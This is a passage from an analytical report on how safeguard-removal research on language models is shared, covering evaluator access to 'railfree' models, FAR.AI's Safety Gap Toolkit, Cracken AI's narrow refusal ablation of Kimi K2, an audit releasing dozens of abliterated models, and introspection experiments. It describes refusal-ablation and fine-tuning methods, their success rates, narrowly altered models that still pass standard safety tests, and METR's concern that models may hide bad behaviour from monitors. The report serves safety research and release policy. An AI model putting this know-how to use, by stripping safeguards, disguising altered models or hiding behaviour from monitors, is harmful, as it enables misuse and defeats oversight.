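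OpenAI gave SecureBio a better version for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to a limited group in June 2026. OpenAI lists two pre-release versions and a "railfree" (helpful-only) one, all tested with the biology filters off. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree version got the highest score yet on the DNA-screening task. It reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program, though a criminal would find the method inconvenient. The version with its refusals intact declined the task, so SecureBio could not have measured this ability with that version alone.

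METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the terms of that test are clearer. METR (2026) used the final version and a railfree one through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers. METR could also read the final version's raw reasoning. It again worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

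METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

SecureBio's published principles are stricter on this point. It asks developers for model versions without filters or safety training, and promises to disclose which versions it tested and for how long. Developers see its reports before publication and may mark confidential business information for removal, but they cannot have results removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio's contracts with developers are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with these principles.

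Other developers also build helpful-only models for testing. Anthropic used one in July 2026 to check whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign on its own, a task the ordinary version refuses. Anthropic found that the model fell well short of doing so. The public learns more from a test like this if an outside evaluator can repeat it.

Some people outside the laboratories can use models with fewer safeguards for their ordinary work. OpenAI invites security professionals to apply for such models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so that they can find flaws in their own software. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking capabilities to a group of testers first and to a wider set of defenders later. This arrangement, called tiered access, gives more capability to users the company has vetted. This form of gating is firmer than a login page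 in front of a download, because users never receive a file they could pass on.

### Remote access compared with handing over the weights

| | Documents only | Remote access | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR's review of the gpt-oss tests | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | None known in these tests |
| Verification | Evaluator can judge the method | Evaluator can also run its own tests | Evaluator can also study the model's internals, train it further and repeat tests later |
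| Security | Altered model stays with the developer | Altered model stays with the developer, who can end access | A second organisation must guard the file, and the developer cannot be sure of getting every copy back |
| Independence | Evaluator relies on the developer's data | Developer chooses the version and the dates | Evaluator can work without the developer's help |

An evaluator with remote access has to trust the developer about which model is answering. SecureBio says the main version of GPT-5.6 Sol it tested was "stated to be" representative of the version OpenAI would launch. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misled SecureBio, but if SecureBio had held a copy of the weights, it could have compared them with a later copy.

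Remote access can also expose the evaluator's questions, because they pass through the developer's computers. A developer that trained on them could raise its next model's score without making the model more capable. SecureBio forbids such training. It also keeps some questions private and regularly compares scores on them with scores on the rest.

Remote access to the altered version of gpt-oss could not have shown whether OpenAI had trained it hard enough. Questioning a finished model does not reveal how much better it would have become with more data. To find out, an evaluator would have to continue the training, which normally requires the weights or a developer willing to run the training for it. Since the unaltered gpt-oss is now public, a well-funded evaluator could start from that, though without OpenAI's private data.

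A copy of the weights would not address all of METR's concerns. METR would still not know OpenAI's risk thresholds or have the right to publish its findings. It also worries that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the systems that monitor them. It says that checking for this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

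The security argument for remote access gets stronger as models improve. An altered gpt-oss would have added little to what people could already download, so lending a copy to a careful evaluator would have been a fairly small risk. A railfree GPT-5.6 Sol has no public equivalent, so a leak could do much more harm. The risk of theft also grows with the number of evaluators holding a copy. OpenAI had several evaluators for GPT-5.5, including SecureBio, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the security company Irregular, and giving each a copy of the model would have created several more places to steal it from. An evaluator that needs to examine or retrain the model could do so on the developer's machines, under a contract that lets the evaluator publish unfavourable results.

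## Publishing the method without the model: the Safety Gap Toolkit and the Kimi K2 study

OpenAI published only an outline of how it had altered gpt-oss. Two other groups gave outsiders much more help in making their own altered models. In July 2025 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released software that removes a model's safeguards and measures what the model can then do. A year later Cracken AI, a company that sells hacking tools to security teams, published a method for weakening one kind of refusal in Kimi K2, a very large open-weight model. The company withheld the altered weights but promised to release its code and data.

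### How FAR.AI measures the safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) started, like OpenAI's team, from the problem that tests of a released model mostly measure its refusals. They found that Meta generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. Alibaba had published a brief test of how often Qwen 2.5 complied with requests about crime and similar subjects, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluations. The toolkit lets outsiders run the missing tests.

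Ideally, such a test would ask a model realistic questions about weapons and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no collection of such questions and answers, and think that publishing one could be a serious security risk. They therefore measure the model's knowledge and its willingness to answer separately, then multiply the two.

The Safety Gap Toolkit measures knowledge with a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but close to dangerous subjects. The software checks which option the model rates as most likely, so it gets an answer even where the model would have refused. To measure willingness, the team had an existing language model generate 1,111 openly harmful questions. Another language model judges how often the tested model complies. The model's "effective dangerous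 capabilities" score is the share of correct answers multiplied by the share of compliant ones. The safety gap is the difference in this score before and after someone removes the safeguards.

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 80% of the multiple-choice questions right. It complies with 5% of harmful requests as released and with 90% after alteration. Its score rises from 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the safety gap is 0.68.

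Multiplying the two figures assumes that a model that gets 80% of harmless multiple-choice questions right would do equally well on harmful questions that offer no options, which is probably false. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their score may overstate the danger for this kind of reason. The score is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much one would help a criminal.

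### Does the gap grow with size?

FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion, and concluded that the gap widens as models get larger. The scores below are calculated from its published figures for biology, with small differences due to rounding.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Score as released | Score after alteration | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
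| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 (405), fine-tuned | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The score after alteration rises with model size because larger models know more, and removing their refusals barely changes what they know. The largest Llama looks like an exception only because FAR.AI could not make a good ablated version of it and used fine-tuning, which removed fewer refusals. When the team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama on the same harmful examples, it scored 0.64, slightly less than the largest one.

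The gap itself follows size less closely. Among the ablated Llama models, it peaks at eight billion parameters because the released 70-billion-parameter model already complied with 18% of the harmful biology questions. Among the Qwen models, it grows with size largely because the small ones hardly refused to begin with. The unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen complied with 75% of these questions. The smallest Qwen complied with 74%, and fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced this to 51%.

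A small safety gap can therefore mean that a model has little dangerous knowledge or that its safeguards were weak to begin with. A developer deciding whether to release weights would learn more from the altered model's score than from the gap. FAR.AI also tested only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### Why FAR.AI published the code

FAR.AI gave its reasons for releasing the toolkit in an announcement, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). It wanted to show how fragile safeguards are and to let others track the safety gap as models grow. It also wanted to make results easier to compare by putting safeguard removal and testing in one package. Finally, it hoped that a standard attack would push developers towards stronger safeguards, as AutoAttack, a set of attacks released in 2020, had done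 in image recognition.

The comparison with AutoAttack is a good argument for a common test, since a developer can make almost any defence look strong by choosing a weak attack. It is less convincing as an argument that publication is safe, because an attack on an image-recognition system typically produces a picture that the system misreads, while a successful run of FAR.AI's software produces a working model that will answer questions about weapons.

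FAR.AI released the harmful test questions without answers, to avoid spreading dangerous information. But it also released 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, for use in fine-tuning. The answers printed in the paper mostly agree to help and then ask for more details, so a criminal would learn little from reading them. But they can be used to train a model to comply, which is why Lermen's team withheld its own training examples in 2023.

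FAR.AI also fine-tuned its models on only the safe answers from a public collection, and this too weakened refusals. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama, it raised compliance with harmful biology questions from about zero to 86%, compared with 73% for the harmful examples. The harmful examples weakened refusals more in some other models, but the result suggests that by 2025 withholding them would no longer have stopped many people.

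Dombrowski and colleagues do not mention releasing any altered weights. Not releasing them would make little difference for models the toolkit can handle, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the code and produce their own. They say they hope their work will lead to better testing and stronger safeguards, but they do not discuss misuse of the toolkit in their impact statement.

Even so, the added risk was probably small. Arditi's team had already published code for refusal ablation, and FAR.AI's version still requires powerful graphics processors and some coding to ablate an unfamiliar type of model. The surge in altered models that 10a Labs recorded came later, with a fully automated tool. But a toolkit does add some convenience, and Nanda came to think that convenience creates demand.

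FAR.AI could have published the tests openly and given the removal code only to researchers who applied for it. Developers would have lost little, since a company that can train a large model can also remove its refusals. Independent researchers would have had to wait somewhat longer, and anyone without access would have found it harder to check results. FAR.AI instead invited the public to contribute new removal methods and suggested extending the software to models of more than a trillion parameters. This invitation is harder to justify than the original release because better removal code helps people who want to misuse models as much as those who want to evaluate them, while better tests mainly help evaluators.

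Other researchers have since taken up the idea of standard tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is a system for testing how well safeguards withstand fine-tuning and other tampering. FAR.AI hoped to encourage this kind of research, though a better test does not by itself make any released model harder to alter.

### Cracken AI's changes to Kimi K2

Security professionals have reason to want fewer refusals, because their routine work of testing clients' defences requires them to do what an attacker would do, and models often decline to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

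Cracken wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) altered Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, to weaken its refusals in cybersecurity alone. They believe the altered model is the first of its kind. They tested it on their own requests and on requests from established public collections.

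| Subject | Refusals on Cracken's own requests | Refusals on public collections |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 100% → 7% | 88% → 51% |
| Misinformation | 100% → 88% | 98% → 74% |
| Illegal goods / illegal activities | 100% → 56% | 91% → 85% |
| Violence | 100% → 75% | Not tested |
| Privacy violations | 100% → 44% | Not tested |
| Explicit content | 100% → 100% | Not tested |
| Chemical and biological | Not tested | 100% → 88% |
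| Harassment | Not tested | 88% → 74% |
| Copyright | Not tested | 50% → 40% |

The altered model still refused about half of the cybersecurity requests from the public collections. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that it complied most readily with requests similar to those they had used to alter it, and less readily the more a request differed from them. This may not matter much to Cracken, which can draw its examples from its own work. For anyone else, 51% is probably a better estimate of the refusal rate than 7%.

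The figures for other subjects are also rough. Apart from cybersecurity, no subject in Cracken's own collection had more than 32 requests, some of them harmless, and explicit content had only 16. A model that complied with one in six explicit requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 16, so the perfect score is weak evidence. The team counted refusals by searching for 31 set phrases, so an evasive or useless answer could count as compliance.

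Hadetskyi and colleagues describe the result as 13 times more selective for cybersecurity than for privacy, the next most affected subject in their collection. Their figures do not seem to support this. Cybersecurity refusals fell by 93 percentage points, less than twice the 56-point fall in privacy refusals.

The team tried the same approach on 24 open-weight models, and Kimi K2 was also one of the best cases. Some models lost refusals across all subjects, others barely changed, and only a few showed a clear difference between subjects. On average, refusals fell most on misinformation, by 22.3 points, although the team was targeting cybersecurity, where they fell by 15.5 points. A researcher who tries to weaken refusals on one subject therefore cannot assume that refusals on other subjects will stay intact.

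### Whom withholding the weights stops

Hadetskyi and colleagues publish their findings and method but not the altered weights, an approach they call "transparency without enablement". They also promise to release the code, evaluation software and datasets when the paper is published. How well this avoids enabling misuse depends on what a would-be user lacks.

Even if Cracken gave the altered model away, people could not run it on a home computer, because the Kimi K2 file is larger than a terabyte. NPR quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, as saying that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now remove a model's safeguards, which may be true of small models but not of this one. If the weights were public, however, somebody with a large enough machine could run the model as an online service for others.

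Withholding the weights mainly stops people who can afford to rent a large machine but cannot alter a model themselves. Those people could instead use one of the "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 that Hadetskyi and colleagues note are already public. These versions refuse only 0–20% of requests in every subject the researchers tested. A criminal would probably prefer one of them to Cracken's narrower version.

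Anyone with the skill and the money can repeat the paper's work. Cracken ran its experiments on rented cloud machines with eight high-end graphics processors and used about 600 processor-hours for all 24 models. Altering one model would take a fraction of that, so a small company or a well-organised criminal group could do it.

The promised code would lower the skill required to alter very large models. FAR.AI could not produce a good ablated version of a 405-billion-parameter Llama, while Cracken's software can edit a model more than twice as large. Others have also produced altered versions, but working code would save the next person time and let them try the method on newer models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two separate evaluations found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, on a par with leading American models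 at certain security tasks. If Cracken's code worked on a model like that, it could matter more than the altered Kimi K2 does. But it might not work, since an earlier GLM model largely resisted the method.

The datasets would probably be more useful to other security companies, and to researchers who want to check Cracken's claims, than to somebody who wants a model with no refusals. When the team first tried more general examples, refusals collapsed in every subject, and it had to refine the examples to get a narrower effect. Somebody who wants to remove all refusals doesn't need the refined examples. If the aim is to avoid enabling misuse, the code therefore seems the most important thing to withhold among those Cracken planned to release.

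Cracken also has commercial reasons to keep its weights private. Sorokin, one of the paper's three authors, is the company's founder and chief executive, and the paper says the work arose because Cracken needed the best possible model for its own operations. The Next Web's *Cracken opens self-serve access to its AI-powered offensive cybersecurity platform* describes a basic service that costs from $199 a month and Cracken Red, an "unrestricted" hacking model available only under enterprise contracts. The paper does not say whether Cracken Red is the altered Kimi K2. A company that sells such a model would be unlikely to give a similar one away, whatever it thought about safety. The safety reason may still be sincere, but withholding the weights is not evidence that it is.

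Withholding the weights from the public does not necessarily keep them inside the company, either. Hadetskyi and colleagues write that they worked in "controlled environments" but do not describe the controls. According to The Next Web, enterprise customers can also choose an air-gapped installation, which normally runs on machines with no outside connection. If the installation includes the model, any customer who chooses it holds a copy and the security of that copy depends on the customer.

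Hadetskyi and colleagues argue that their openness helps safety researchers compare ways of training models to refuse. Refusal rates fell most in models trained with direct preference optimization, typically by about 30 percentage points. But this comparison is hard to interpret because training methods and developers overlap. For example, all the models trained with one of the more resistant methods came from Alibaba. Among those, the refusal rate fell by 38.9 points in a model with eight billion parameters and by 1.4 points in one with 14 billion, so the method cannot be the whole explanation. Readers can see these problems only because the paper reports results for every model and from both collections of requests.

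### Is it safer to weaken refusals on one subject only?

Hadetskyi and colleagues tell security companies that they can alter a model for one subject "without compromising other ethical boundaries". Their results contradict this, because on the study's own test requests, more than half of the refusals about privacy disappeared, as did almost half of those about illegal goods.

The chemical and biological result is more worrying, although refusals fell by less. The original Kimi K2 refused all 50 of these requests, and the altered version complied with about six. Cracken's own collection contained no such requests, so a company that tested only with that collection would have missed the problem. Nobody checked whether the six answers would be useful, but a security firm does not need them, and an attacker who wanted help with a weapon could keep asking.

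The narrow change is still safer than general ablation in some situations. An employee who casually misuses the altered Kimi K2, or a customer who uses it outside the agreed work, will get far more refusals than from one of the public "uncensored" versions. The remaining refusals offer little protection against a determined thief, because anyone who holds the weights can remove those too. They also don't apply to cybersecurity, where the model is supposed to comply and could do serious damage in the wrong hands.

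A narrow change can also be harder to detect than ordinary ablation, which makes a model clearly fail standard safety tests. In *RepIt*, Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025) weakened refusals about weapons of mass destruction in five open-weight models and left other refusals mostly in place. The altered models complied with roughly 40–70% of the weapons requests but only about 10% of other harmful ones, and they still looked safe on standard tests. A hosting platform or customer that ran only those tests could mistake such a model for an unaltered one.

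Siu and colleagues published their code but held back the weapons requests while they set up gated access to them. This keeps the requests out of general circulation but does less to stop imitators, because by their own account the method needs very few examples, which a capable user could write. They argue that the risk of individual misuse is no greater than with earlier methods, which removed even more refusals. This is a reasonable argument about the marginal risk of misuse, but their main worry is that altered models could pass safety tests. The argument does not address that risk, because the earlier methods are poorly suited to producing such models.

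They also recommend that anyone who alters a model in this way label it with the subjects affected. A label would help honest users of Cracken's model, who might otherwise assume that its refusals about privacy were intact, but someone trying to disguise a dangerous model would leave the label off.

Limiting a change to one subject works better when the developer also controls who can use the model. In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. According to Axios, one tier gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and the other gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for more advanced work such as confirming that a security flaw can be exploited. Customers do not hold the weights, so they cannot ablate the refusals that remain. Cracken could control access to its altered model in the same way, but only for customers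 who do not run it on their own machines.

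## Releasing most of the altered models: a 2026 audit of ten open-weight models

Cracken withheld its altered version of Kimi K2 and promised to release only code and data. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, made 46 altered versions of ten open-weight models and released most of the weights as well as code and data. Anyone can download 36 of the altered models. Another five are available to anyone who logs in to Hugging Face and shares their contact details, and he withheld the last five.

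The audit tested whether newer models resist refusal ablation better than older ones, as the developer of one removal method had claimed. It compared five pairs of older and newer models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, by sending every altered model 972 harmful requests. There was no uniform trend. After refusal directions were ablated, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older one's. With a newer method that does not rely on a refusal direction, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Most of these figures come from a single run. Repeat runs on the two smallest models changed refusal rates by a median of 9.4 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that older and newer models differ.

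The table shows what he did with each model. "After" is the refusal rate of his most compliant version. For OLMo-2-32B, this rate is calculated from the differences he published.

| Original model | Young's decision | Refusals before → after | Altered versions by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 public | 76.8% → 3.9% | Found and tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 public | 89.9% → 14.0% | Found and tested |
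| Gemma-2-27B | 5 withheld | 88.3% → 26.6% | Found, not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5 public | 89.3% → 0.6% | Found and tested |
| OLMo-2-32B | 5 gated | 83.2% → 0.5% | None found |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 5 public | 84.1% → 10.8% | Found and tested |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 4 public | 55.7% → 3.7% | Found, not tested |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4 public | 73.6% → 4.0% | Found and tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 public | 72.1% → 4.7% | Found, not tested |
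| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 public | 88.5% → 18.0% | Found, not tested |

The number of public models is a poor measure of the risk because the models vary widely in how often they refuse. Ten of the 36 refuse fewer than 10% of the harmful requests, while nine still refuse more than half. One altered Gemma-4-31B refuses slightly more often than the original because the edit failed.

### Were comparable models already public?

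Young's main defence is a marginal-risk argument. Other people had already published altered versions of nine of his ten models, so he expected his own to add little risk. He claims only that comparable models exist, not that they work equally well.

He tested eight of these existing versions, covering five of the original models. Four refused less than his own best version of the same model. An existing version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 14.0% for his, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average scores on five tests of ability stayed within a point of the originals' scores. The argument is stronger than he makes it for these two models, since anyone looking for a compliant model would prefer the existing version.

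The argument is weaker for Gemma-4-31B. Young's most compliant version refused only 0.6% of the requests, so the existing public version can hardly have refused fewer. Gemma-4-31B also scored highest of the ten original models on a test of advanced general knowledge, so its altered version is probably the release most likely to have helped somebody. Young established that altered versions of Mistral-Small-2409 and the two smallest Qwen models existed, but not how often they refuse, so his own could be the most compliant ones available.

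However, somebody who wants help with malware would probably use the most capable altered model that their computer can run, rather than compare versions of one particular model such as Mistral-Small-2409. Because an altered Qwen3.8-27B that refuses 1.4% of requests is public, a better version of an older or smaller model adds very little. Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026, and by early November people other than Young had published at least two altered versions of it. Young's 36 public models are also a small addition to the total. At the rate 10a Labs recorded in early 2026, people uploaded that many original altered models about every three days.

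Refusal rates are a rough guide to danger. Of the larger altered models' answers that Young's main automatic judge did not count as refusals, one classifier rated 75.1% as harmful and another rated 55.8% as harmful.

The existence of other altered models does not justify everything he released. His code includes a corrected version of one removal method, and a new method has no public equivalent. The new method left fewer refusals in all four models he tried it on, but it probably adds little risk because two of them lost much of their general ability.

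### Why publish the exact weights?

Young published the settings of every run, so readers can in principle rebuild his altered models from the originals. He argues that they also need his exact weights, because a rebuilt model may behave differently.

His evidence for this is a check on the finished models. While searching for the best edit, he counted how many of 100 harmful requests each altered model refused, and he counted again after building the final files. In 37 of the 46 models, the second count was within two refusals of the first. The newer removal method caused the clearest problem, because it recomputes the edit each time a file is built. The count changed by five to nine in all four models he rebuilt with this method on a different type of graphics processor, but by no more than two in the four he rebuilt on the original processor.

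This is a good reason to give other researchers the weights of models altered by the newer method, but a weaker reason to release the rest, most of which behaved almost the same after rebuilding. Young also rebuilt all ten altered versions of the two smallest models on the computer he had first used, and got files identical to the ones he had tested.

The drift matters to a researcher checking a percentage, but whether a model refuses 16 or 21 requests in 100 makes little difference to a criminal. Anyone with a suitable machine can use the published settings to closely copy any of the 46 models, including the ones Young withheld. Even a full search for a new edit took him a median of 18 minutes with the older methods and 81 minutes with the newer one. So, as with Arditi's published code, withholding the weights as well would have protected very little.

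Even the same weights can produce different results. One altered version of Gemma-2-27B refused 74 of the 100 requests under one software setting and 52 under another because its configuration file was missing a line. Young found and fixed the fault.

His other reason is that a fixed set of altered models gives people something to test defences and detectors on. A hosting platform that wants to recognise altered models needs samples, ideally several made from the same original by different methods, and Young's collection provides them. The collection is less useful for testing whether a model resists ablation, because the researcher has to try ablating that model, and an altered copy of an undefended one doesn't help.

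This reason is also hard to reconcile with the marginal-risk argument. If comparable models are easy to find, researchers can test many detectors on those. Young adds a matched set with known methods and test results, but the descriptions he posted with the models do not name the paper. Someone who finds one of the models on Hugging Face may not realise that it belongs to a set or that its refusal rate is known.

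Both reasons concern a fairly small number of specialists. Young could have sent the weights to researchers on request and published a checksum for each file (a short code calculated from its contents) so they could confirm they had the right one. He already includes checksums with most of the models.

### The Gemma licence

Young withheld the altered versions of Gemma-2-27B because he could not determine whether Google's terms allowed him to redistribute them. Under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, people may distribute modified versions if they pass on the terms, mark the files they changed, include a notice and follow the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. That policy forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", but the terms don't define a safety filter.

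His doubt seems reasonable, because developers often use "filter" to mean a separate program that screens requests and answers, not a trained refusal. But in the same clause, Google also forbids intentionally driving a modified Gemma to violate the policy. Sending 972 harmful requests to an altered model comes close to doing that. So does a lot of ordinary safety testing of the unaltered model, which Google presumably did not mean to ban.

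If the clause does cover refusal ablation, withholding the weights doesn't prevent a breach. Google restricts how people use Gemma as well as how they share it, so making and testing the altered models would already have broken the terms. Google may then end its agreement with the user, and if it does, the user must delete every copy, including private ones.

Young was also late to withhold the models. They were still public on 6 November 2026, when he repaired their configuration files. He checked the licences on 8 November and made the models private the next day, but anyone who had already downloaded one could keep it.

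The decision did little to prevent misuse, and Young does not present it as a safety measure. His most compliant altered Gemma-2-27B still refused 26.6% of the harmful requests, more than his best version of any other model. Other people's altered versions were also on Hugging Face. Young could publish altered versions of Gemma-4-31B because Google released Gemma 4 under Apache-2.0, a common open-source licence that does not restrict use. This newer model is far more capable, scoring 85.6% on the general knowledge test, compared with 42.8% for the original Gemma-2-27B.

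### What a licence can prevent

Young kept the original licence on every model he released. He added the use restrictions from the OpenRAIL++ licence to the Apache-2.0 models. Mistral-Small-2409's research licence allows him to share altered versions, but only for non-commercial research.

He acknowledges that a licence "is not a technical control". It states what people may do with a file, but the file runs the same way if they ignore it. Somebody planning a fraud is unlikely to be deterred by a licence. Anyone can also easily and lawfully avoid the added restrictions by taking an original model under plain Apache-2.0 and altering it themselves.

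Licences affect people who have something to lose by breaking them. A company with lawyers would hesitate to build a product on a research-only model, and Google's terms changed what Young published. But few such people are the ones a researcher worries about when deciding whether to release an altered model.

### The gate on OLMo-2-32B

Young found altered versions made by other people for all of the ten models except OLMo-2-32B, from the research institute Ai2. His marginal-risk argument therefore didn't apply to that model, and he put his five altered versions of it behind a gate that automatically approves access requests.

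Gated models on Hugging Face use automatic approval by default, according to the company's *Hub documentation*. Any user who has an account and shares their personal information with the model's author gets access without waiting for anyone to make a decision. Young himself says that the gate records access without limiting who can obtain the weights.

The record of who downloaded the models lets the researcher see how many people want them and warn those people if he finds a fault. If one of the models were used in a crime, the list might give investigators a lead. It may also deter some people who don't want their names recorded. But someone with bad intentions can open an account under a false name, and the list leaves out everyone who gets a copy from an earlier downloader. Hugging Face lets authors withdraw a user's access at any time, which blocks further downloads but doesn't remove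 the copy the user already has.

The alternative is manual approval, in which the author decides on each request. In its instructions for gated datasets, Hugging Face shows how authors can also ask applicants for details such as their company and country. Young could have asked each applicant for a university address and a short project description. That would have taken some of his time but would probably have turned away most casual users.

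Ungated copies also let people bypass manual approval. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complains about a long wait for access to some of Meta's Llama models and is advised to use an ungated copy.

The gated models are among the most compliant in Young's study. One refused only about 0.5% of the harmful requests, although it had lost some general ability, and another refused 3.6%. These models had no public equivalents, yet Young restricted them only with a gate that anyone can pass. He used his strictest measure on altered Gemma models that still refused many harmful requests and had public equivalents.

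The practical risk was probably still small. OLMo-2-32B scored 52.6% on the general knowledge test, well below several models whose altered versions are public. Perhaps nobody else had altered it because few people wanted to. Young also published the settings for rebuilding these five models, so a stricter gate on the weights alone would have stopped only people who could not use those settings. The precedent is more worrying, because if a researcher altered a leading open-weight model before anyone else had, everyone who asked could get the altered version through the same gate.

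### Labels without the answers

Young sent 1,322 requests, 350 of them harmless, to each of 74 models, including the originals and other people's altered versions. He kept all 97,828 answers private but published labels for each one, showing whether automatic judges counted it as a refusal, whether it contained a typical refusal phrase and whether it was gibberish. This discloses more than reporting only totals but less than publishing every answer, as Sokhansanj did.

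Readers can learn much more from the labels than from totals. For example, Young's totals show that Gemma-4-31B refused more requests than Gemma-2-27B after their refusal directions were ablated. Sorting the requests by source shows that the whole increase came from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. The newer model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older model's on those requests and 6.8 points lower on requests from public collections. Young reports this himself, but anyone with the labels could have discovered it and can look for any similar problems he missed.

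The labels do not let readers check whether the judge was right. Young relied mainly on WildGuard, a language model that its developers trained to recognise refusals and harmful content. He cites published comparisons between such judges and human raters, which use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In SORRY-Bench, a 2025 study of refusal tests that Young cites, WildGuard scored 0.61 against human labels, compared with 0.37 for searching for set phrases and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned for the task. If WildGuard and the human raters each counted half of the answers as refusals, a kappa of 0.61 would mean they agreed on about 80% of all answers, since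 (0.805 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.61.

Nobody has validated WildGuard on the answers of altered models. These answers may be harder to judge because such models often comply and then add a warning, or help with only part of a request. A second study that Young cites found that rewriting harmful answers as stories raised the share that WildGuard missed from 2% to 12%, so an unusual style can mislead it.

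Young's figures also suggest that altered models' answers are harder to judge. On the original models, WildGuard and the search for refusal phrases agreed with a kappa of 0.73. On his 42 main altered models, kappa fell to 0.39, and the two methods disagreed on 11,562 of 40,824 answers (28%). Readers can use the labels to find the disputed answers, but they cannot read the answers themselves to see which method was right.

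Ai2 developed both WildGuard and the OLMo models. The training data for both OLMo models included about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's training set, so WildGuard might rate their answers differently from other models' answers. When Young used another judge, Qwen3Guard, the difference between the old and new OLMo models shrank only from 36.9 to 32.3 points. Across all 42 altered models, the two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.82. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that a person would agree with them.

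Young recommends that people who run such audits have humans label 100 disputed and 50 undisputed answers for each pair of models. For his five pairs that would have been 750 answers, but he did not do this check. He could have reported the results as a few percentages without printing any harmful text. Publishing only the opening words of each answer, as Volkov did, would have settled fewer of the disputes, because many of the phrases that caused them appear later in long answers.

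Readers can also check most of the labels themselves, because most of the models are public. A researcher can download a model, generate the disputed answers again and read them. The new answers should be almost the same as the originals, because Young had each model always choose the most likely next piece of text. Young's evaluation jobs took less than half an hour each on average, so this is practical for anyone with a large enough graphics processor. The researcher would have to rebuild the withheld Gemma models before checking them.

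A criminal can do the same, so withholding the answers in this study did little except keep them from people who might come across them by accident. Withholding them protects more when a team also keeps its altered weights private, but readers then have to trust the automatic judge unless the team lets an outsider read a sample.

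## Using the smallest intervention that answers the question: the introspection experiments

Young looked for edits that left as few refusals as possible, because he was measuring how well refusal ablation works. Researchers who study something else may need to weaken refusal only slightly, or not at all. Some study introspection, a model's ability to notice and report what is happening inside it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues used refusal ablation to test whether refusal training hides this ability.

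### What ablation did to introspection

A model represents a concept, such as bread, as a pattern in its internal activity. Researchers can "inject" the concept by adding this pattern while the model is doing something unrelated. Macar's team told the model that they would inject a "thought" in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Another language model judged the answers.

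The team suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they ablated refusal in Google's Gemma 3 27B. In trials with an injected concept, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate at which it both detected the concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms, in which the model reported a concept when the team had injected none, rose from 0% to 7.3%.

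A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had no chat training, reported detecting something in about 40% of trials whether or not the team injected anything. The ablated model's detection rate was 56.5 points above its false-alarm rate, so it was not just answering yes more often.

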